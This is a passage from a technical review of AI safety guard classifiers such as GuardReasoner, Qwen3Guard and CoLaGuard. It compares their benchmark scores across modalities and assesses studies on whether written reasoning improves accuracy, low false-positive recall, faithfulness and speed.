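| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | Yes | 80.03 | 75.83 |
| WildGuard 7B | No | 77.14 | 74.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | No | 76.36 | 78.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | No | 62.77 | 60.01 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a label-only guard. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it returns a harm category and a verdict of safe, unsafe or controversial. When it checks a response, it also indicates whether the response is a refusal. Controversial items count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

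Qwen3Guard's prompt score differs by 8 points between loose and strict mode, mostly because of ToxicChat, where it scores 82.02% in loose mode and 63.55% in strict mode. A developer who used loose mode for prompts and strict mode for responses would get better scores than every GuardReasoner model on both tasks. But choosing the better mode for each task after seeing the test results overstates Qwen3Guard's performance. In either mode alone, it beats every GuardReasoner model on one task but scores below at least one of them on the other. It was also trained on 1.19 million examples, more than six times as many as GuardReasoner-Omni. At the least, a label-only guard with enough data can match reasoning guards of similar size on text.

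Both of the newer Omni models beat GuardReasoner 8B on text prompts but trail it by about 2 points on text responses. Much of that gap comes from BeaverTails, where GuardReasoner 8B scores 88.97% and the Omni models about 72.5%, although all three models were trained on BeaverTails data.

### Results on images, video and audio

On image prompts, GuardReasoner-Omni 7B averages 92.42%, against 76.13% for GuardReasoner-VL 7B and 38.76% for Llama Guard 4. SPA-VL, where Omni scores 99.63%, accounts for nearly half the weight in this average. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that SPA-VL's requests are harmful by construction. A guard that flagged everything in such a set would score 100%. Without SPA-VL, the averages are 85.8% for Omni and 75.0% for GuardReasoner-VL. The best evidence of real progress comes from HoliSafe, which is not among Omni's listed training sources. Omni scores 92.58% on it,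 against 74.40% for GuardReasoner-VL.

Omni 7B averages 81.18% on video prompts. GuardReasoner-VL 7B averages 68.96%, but it had to judge 16 still frames from each video, and any flagged frame flagged the whole video. Omni's results against specialised video detectors are mixed. It matches HolmesVAU, a detector of unusual events, on one benchmark and beats it on two. SafeWatch, a closed video guard for which only accuracy figures exist, leads Omni 7B by 96.4% to 89.7% on surveillance footage of crimes and by 79.8% to 57.4% on FVC, a set of debunked and verified user videos. Omni is slightly ahead on a third set, which contains violent scenes.

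The only competing model in the audio comparison is Qwen3-Omni, a general model with 30 billion parameters. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B scores 86.00% on prompts and 87.76% on responses, compared with 83.59% and 85.60% for Qwen3-Omni. Both models score almost 100% on two of the five prompt benchmarks. On MuTox, a collection of toxic and harmless speech in many languages, GuardReasoner-Omni scores only 45.43%.

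*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found that guards raised many false alarms on ordinary, harmless questions about images, speech and video. The last column below shows the guards' average score, out of 100, for catching harmful requests that don't use jailbreaks.

| Model | Harmless images flagged | Harmless speech flagged | Harmless video flagged | Detection score |
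|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 3% | 5% | 4% | 77.9 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 73.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 21% | 37% | 47% | 90.1 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 20% | 23% | 59% | 88.5 |

All four models come from the same family of base models, and the first is the 7B base itself. GuardReasoner-Omni's training greatly improved its detection score, to the highest in the main comparison, but also caused false alarms that would make it hard to use on ordinary video. One likely cause is training on sets such as SPA-VL and VLSBench, whose requests are all harmful. The test may also be somewhat unfair to GuardReasoner-Omni, because every model received the same prompt, which asked for a verdict and a category in a format it was not trained on. Its own prompt might give better results.

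The models' high recall also did not carry over to all unfamiliar material. The 7B model caught 8% of harmful requests presented as video alone in a benchmark outside its training data, and the 3B model caught 18%. The guards and general models that could take video averaged 42%.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover single kinds of input and pairs, such as text with audio, but very few combinations of three or more. They also note that what counts as harmful varies between platforms and cultures, which can change the correct label in borderline cases. GuardReasoner-Omni's standard prompt, like the first GuardReasoner's, does not define "harmful".

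## October 2025 to late 2026: tests of whether the reasoning improves or explains the verdict

Comparing classifiers trained from the same base model, with and without reasoning, can show what GuardReasoner's reasoning contributes. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison for the first GuardReasoner, and other researchers have since repeated it with different results.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

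Liu and colleagues trained each base model on their mixed data twice, once on the labels alone and once with the reasoning. They also trained a label-only version on WildGuard's data, the largest part of the mix. These are the F1 scores for the 8B model, in percent:

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
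| Labels only, mixed data | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| R-SFT, mixed data | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
| R-SFT and HS-DPO | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

On the mixed data, reasoning seems to add almost 16 points, but the label-only model is suspiciously weak. It scores 11 points below the model trained only on WildGuard's share of the same data, and its refusal score is 31 points lower. Liu and colleagues call the two label-only versions comparable and don't explain the drop. On responses, where the mixed label-only model held up, the reasoning model (R-SFT) leads by only 0.28 points. The weak spots are different at 3B, where the label-only model does badly on responses and refusals but gets 78.05% on prompts, against 80.00% with reasoning. Results this erratic look more like a fault in the label-only training, or in how the team read its outputs, than a limit on what a model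 can learn from labels.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (June 2026), Na trained Llama 3.2 1B on GuardReasoner's data with and without the reasoning, keeping all other settings the same and running each version three times. The average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. Liu and colleagues' label-only model of the same size had scored 74.71%, so the 6.3-point gain they reported for R-SFT at 1B depended on a weak baseline. The released GuardReasoner 1B, which had longer training and HS-DPO, reached 82.05% under Na's scoring, only 0.6 points above Na's label-only model.

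In Na's comparison, both versions were trained for one pass over the data, updating only a small set of added weights, whereas Liu and colleagues trained the whole model for three passes. More training might help the reasoning version more, since it has far more text to learn. Na's conclusion extends the finding to 3B, but the evidence there compares GuardReasoner 3B's published score with that of a different kind of model, not a label-only 3B model.

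LeanGuard is an encoder with 395 million parameters, which reads the whole input at once and outputs labels without generating text. It averaged 82.90%, above the 1B and 3B GuardReasoners and about a point below the 8B. As Na acknowledges, LeanGuard has a newer base model, so the result shows that a small label-only guard can do well on these benchmarks, not that reasoning is useless. LeanGuard still scored 80.56% when trained with 30% of its labels randomly corrupted. Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the corrupted labels, so this result doesn't show that LeanGuard is more robust than one.

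The best evidence for 8B models comes from Nvidia's *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025). The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data with and without reasoning, and repeated the comparison on Google's Gemma 3 4B. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, was shown the correct labels when it wrote the reasoning, as GPT-4o had been for GuardReasoner. The team then filtered out reasoning that rambled or mentioned those labels.

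| Study | Base model | Labels only, F1 (%) | With reasoning, F1 (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.71 | 81.01 | +6.30 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 72.74 | 81.94 | +9.20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.48 | 83.34 | +15.86 |
| Na | Llama 3.2 1B | 81.42 | 81.35 | −0.07 |
| Na | T5 220M | 80.02 | 72.97 | −7.05 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 84.1 | +0.9 |
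| Sreedhar and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 80.7 | 83.0 | +2.3 |

The Nvidia averages leave out refusals and use a somewhat different set of benchmarks, so only the differences can be compared between studies. Na gives little weight to the T5 result, which probably reflects how that older model generates text. Apart from that result, the gain from reasoning shrinks to between zero and about two points when the label-only baseline is competent. OmniGuard reports gains of similar size.

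### Unfamiliar data and policies set by the operator

In the Nvidia study, reasoning produced a small average gain but a larger one on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, whose standard of harm differs from WildGuard's. F1 on that benchmark rose from 72.4% to 79.3% for Llama and from 65.7% to 75.8% for Gemma. On WildGuard's own test prompts, reasoning slightly lowered both models' scores. These results are much stronger evidence that reasoning helps a guard on unfamiliar data than the single example Liu and colleagues offered. But the Nvidia models received a list of harm categories to reason about, which GuardReasoner's instruction lacks, and GuardReasoner 8B scored only 72.00% on the same OpenAI benchmark.

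Sreedhar and colleagues also tested policies given to the guard only when it is in use. They used two benchmarks: DynaGuardrail, which includes bans on financial and tax advice, and CoSApien, which has settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that permits slurs. Reasoning raised the Llama model's average from 84.5% to 87.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from CoSApien, where the score rose from 81.8% to 88.2%, plausibly because a guard there has to apply the written rule instead of what it learned in training. With Gemma, however, the average rose only from 83.1% to 83.4%. The CoSApien scores are also noisy, with a standard deviation of about two points across repeated runs of the same reasoning model.

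The team has weaker evidence for its claim that reasoning guards need less data. Models trained with reasoning averaged 74.6% with 500 random examples, 78.0% with 1,000, 82.8% with 2,500 and 84.0% with 5,000, and the full training set added almost nothing. But the team trained no label-only models on the small subsets, so the plateau may come from the task rather than the reasoning. Na's label-only encoder reached 81.43% with a quarter of GuardReasoner's data, so label-only training levels off too, although that quarter is still about 32,000 examples.

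In another experiment, Sreedhar and colleagues separated the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of writing it out before answering. They trained one model on an even mix of examples with and without reasoning, with a marker to select the mode. On the standard benchmarks, it scored 84.7% when it answered directly and 84.6% when it reasoned first, while the model trained on labels alone scored 83.2%. Training on reasoning seems to have helped, but writing it out for each query added nothing. On the operators' policies, the model scored slightly higher when it reasoned first (86.8% against 85.5%).

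### Catching harm when false alarms must be rare

F1 measures a guard's performance at one setting, usually its default. A company running a guard often needs a lower false-positive rate than that setting gives. At a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day blocks 10,000 of them. The operator can raise the guard's threshold until the rate is low enough. The relevant measure is then recall at that fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmful content the guard still catches.

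Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured this at Apple. They trained Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's data and had it classify the test items both after reasoning and directly:

| Measure (%) | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default setting | 80.6 | 76.9 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Recall at a 3% false-positive rate | 32.2 | 54.8 |
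| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0 | 62.6 |

With reasoning, the model was more accurate at its default setting, but it wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless items. When that rate was limited to 1%, the model caught about a third as much harmful content with reasoning as without it.

The cause lies in the scores Chegini and colleagues used to rank items, which were the probabilities that the model gave to the word "Unsafe" as its verdict. When a model has written several sentences arguing that a request is harmful, "Unsafe" is almost certain to come next, whether the argument is good or bad. Mistaken flags then score as high as correct ones, and no threshold can separate them. For one harmless prompt from ToxicChat, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as a general Llama model reasoned. Large reasoning models without guard training had the same problem. QwQ-32B caught 31.7%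 of harmful items at the 1% rate without reasoning and 8.1% with it.

Na found a similar gap, with LeanGuard at 44.8% and the reasoning guard at 10.1%. But the two models also differ in architecture, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

Both results depend on how the researchers extracted the score. The probability of the verdict word measures how sure the model is given the reasoning it has just written, not how likely it is to write the same reasoning again. Sampling several answers and counting how many end in "harmful" might rank prompts more usefully, but it would take several times the computation, and neither study reports trying it. Chegini and colleagues tested a simpler change, telling QwQ-32B to flag only what it was at least 90% certain about. This raised its recall on ToxicChat at a 1% false-positive rate from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct answers generally remained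 better.

The exact figures are also less reliable on small benchmarks. XSTest has 446 responses, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows at most four. A handful of confident mistakes or wrong labels can push recall to zero, which was the trained model's score there with reasoning. The direction of the effect is more reliable because it appears across many models and datasets.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

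An explanation is faithful if it reports what led to the verdict, and a readable explanation may not be faithful. A guard model could arrive at "harmful" before generating any reasoning, then produce a sensible argument for that label.

Na argues that this happens, based on two measurements. In the first, the guard generated its reasoning several times for each input, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. The second used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Na trained the probe on activations from the moment of the verdict and applied it to activations from early in the reasoning. Its average confidence in the "harmful" label was about 0.67 at both points.

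Neither measurement shows that the model reaches its verdict before it reasons. Every repeated answer in Na's test contained reasoning, so the test shows that the verdicts are stable, but not that the model could have reached them without reasoning. The probe result is weak evidence because average confidence can stay flat while confidence rises on some inputs and falls on others. An early sign of harmfulness may also be only a preliminary assessment that later steps can overturn.

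The Apple experiment tested this more directly by making the model answer without reasoning to see whether its verdicts changed. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 84.8% on XSTest and raised it from 86.7% to 92.6% on ToxicChat, so it must have changed at least about 11% of the verdicts on XSTest and 6% on ToxicChat. In a separate comparison, a Llama 8B model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 others. These results are evidence against the view that the reasoning merely restates a verdict the model has already reached. They may exaggerate the role of reasoning in the trained model, though, because it was apparently trained only on examples with reasoning, which put it at a disadvantage when it had to answer directly.

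Even reasoning that affects the verdict may not explain it accurately. A stricter test would replace the guard's reasoning with an argument for the opposite label, or remove the step that supposedly mattered, and check whether the verdict changes accordingly. Neither Na nor Chegini and colleagues ran such a test.

### Reasoning that contradicts the verdict

A guard's written reasoning sometimes doesn't support the verdict that follows it. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, distinguish two such failures. In under-enforcement, the guard identifies harm in its reasoning but labels the content "safe", while in over-enforcement it finds the content acceptable but labels it "unsafe". They found both in a guard they had trained on written reasoning in the ordinary way, but they show the rates only in a chart.

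Wang and colleagues measure consistency with a score that combines two grades. A language model grades, from 1 to 10, whether the reasoning applies the safety policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from that reasoning. To raise the score, they first discard training examples that score low. They then locate the parts of the network most involved in writing the reasoning and choosing the verdict, and train the model to keep the activity of these parts close to a pattern taken from highly consistent examples. For their 7B model, this second step raised the score from 9.11 to 9.39 on prompts and from 9.09 to 9.41 on responses. F1 rose by 0.5 points on prompts and 0.9 points on responses.

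An average above 9 doesn't measure how often the guard contradicts itself, because the grader also deducts points for lesser faults such as a missed type of harm. Higher consistency also doesn't guarantee better verdicts, since a guard can argue coherently for the wrong answer. In the same study, a version trained with DPO scored higher on consistency, at 9.65 and 9.71, but about 0.8 points lower on F1. The team didn't publish consistency scores for GuardReasoner, so its rate of contradictions is unknown.

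Consistency is still useful because when the verdict follows from the written argument, a moderator can check that argument against the policy, even if the model reached the verdict some other way. Faithfulness matters more to a developer who wants to fix a recurring mistake or predict the next one, because correcting a reason that didn't influence the verdict won't change the model's verdicts.

### Running costs and hidden reasoning

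On one H100 GPU, Liu and colleagues measured 260 output tokens and 35.77 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner 8B, against 17 tokens and 13.87 milliseconds for their label-only model. Training GuardReasoner 8B took about 31 GPU-hours, against 21 for the label-only model. Generating fifteen times as many tokens took only 2.6 times as long, probably because the software processed many queries together, so the 35.77 milliseconds measures throughput rather than how long a user waits. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, measured 4,408 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner 8B on the same type of GPU. That delay before every answer would be hard to accept in a chatbot.

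Sreedhar and colleagues shortened the reasoning from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15, which cut the extra time compared with a label-only guard from 171% to 35%. The average F1 on standard benchmarks stayed at 84.1%, but the score on the operators' policies dropped from 87.8% to 85.4%, which removed most of the benefit of reasoning.

Sai and colleagues built CoLaGuard, a guard that reasons without writing its reasoning out. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, then takes that word as input before producing the next one. CoLaGuard skips the word and feeds a version of the internal state back in. Training begins with written reasoning from GuardReasoner's dataset. In each later stage, hidden steps replace one more written step, until six hidden steps replace the whole explanation. The team chose six because about 80% of the training examples have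 at most six written steps.

| Model (8B) | Time per query (ms) | Output tokens | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 4,408 | 289.4 | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard | 342 | 12.9 | 83.78 |

CoLaGuard is almost 13 times as fast with the same average score. The average here weights each benchmark equally and excludes refusals. It's less clear whether the hidden steps do anything like reasoning. When Sai and colleagues removed them from the finished model, F1 fell to 80.92%, but they had trained that model to rely on those steps. They did not train a label-only version on the same data, and Na's results suggest that such a model might score nearly as well.

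When the reasoning is hidden, a moderator receives only a label, as with Llama Guard, and no explanation. Sai and colleagues warn that this may make biases from the training data harder to detect. Na proposes using a label-only guard and generating an explanation only when someone asks for one. This would save most of the computation, but the explanation would come after the verdict and so could not have influenced it.
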